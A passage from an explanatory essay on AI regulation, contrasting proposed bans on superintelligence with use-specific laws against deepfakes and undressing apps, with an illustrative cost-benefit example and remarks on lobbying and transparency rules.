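Reason's critic Del Schlangen objects on principle that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. Many accepted laws do the same. For example, a new type of aircraft may not carry airline passengers until regulators have certified it, even though it has never crashed. But regulators know how to test an aircraft and manufacturers know what they have to prove, while no comparable test yet exists for a superintelligence.

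### Why present harms lead to bans on uses

Evidence of harm does not alone determine how strict AI laws and proposals are. Governments have answered the best-documented harms mostly with rules about particular uses, while the proposals to forbid whole systems rest mainly on a harm that has not happened. The *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) from Steptoe, an American law firm, lists a bill that passed the Senate in January 2026 and would let victims sue whoever makes or distributes sexual deepfakes of them. Another bill would forbid distributing deceptive AI-generated recordings or images of election candidates, but neither bill would take image generators off the market.

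One reason is that legislators can see what to forbid once a harm has happened. They know that some people use image generators to humiliate classmates, and that far more people use them for posters and birthday cards. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the generators cause 100 units of harm a year and provide 300 units of benefit. Withdrawing them would leave people 200 units worse off. If a ban on the abusive uses prevented 60 units of harm but lost 5 units of benefit because the generators refused some lawful requests by mistake, people would be 55 units better off. An app made only for undressing people in images has almost no benefit to lose, so the European Union could ban the sale of such apps outright.

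Present harms are usually limited, too. A court can award damages to an artist or a defamed politician, and legislators can tighten a law that fails. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence expect no chance to fix a failed law. They also think no use of an uncontrollable system would be safe, so in their view a ban on particular uses would protect nobody. Their conclusion follows if they are right about the danger, which remains speculative.

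Politics probably matters too. Companies can pay lobbyists to defend a product that already has customers, so legislators may have let some products that do more harm than good stay on sale.

Bans on uses also do not address much of what Gebru and her colleagues complained about. A company exploits workers and takes artists' pictures while making a model, before any customer has used it, and it can gain too much power by selling a product that everyone uses lawfully. The DAIR statement proposed transparency and accountability to address these problems. Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree with most supporters of a ban, also think transparency rules would help, whatever AI turns out to be. In their 2026 essay, they were still waiting for concrete federal action on such rules.
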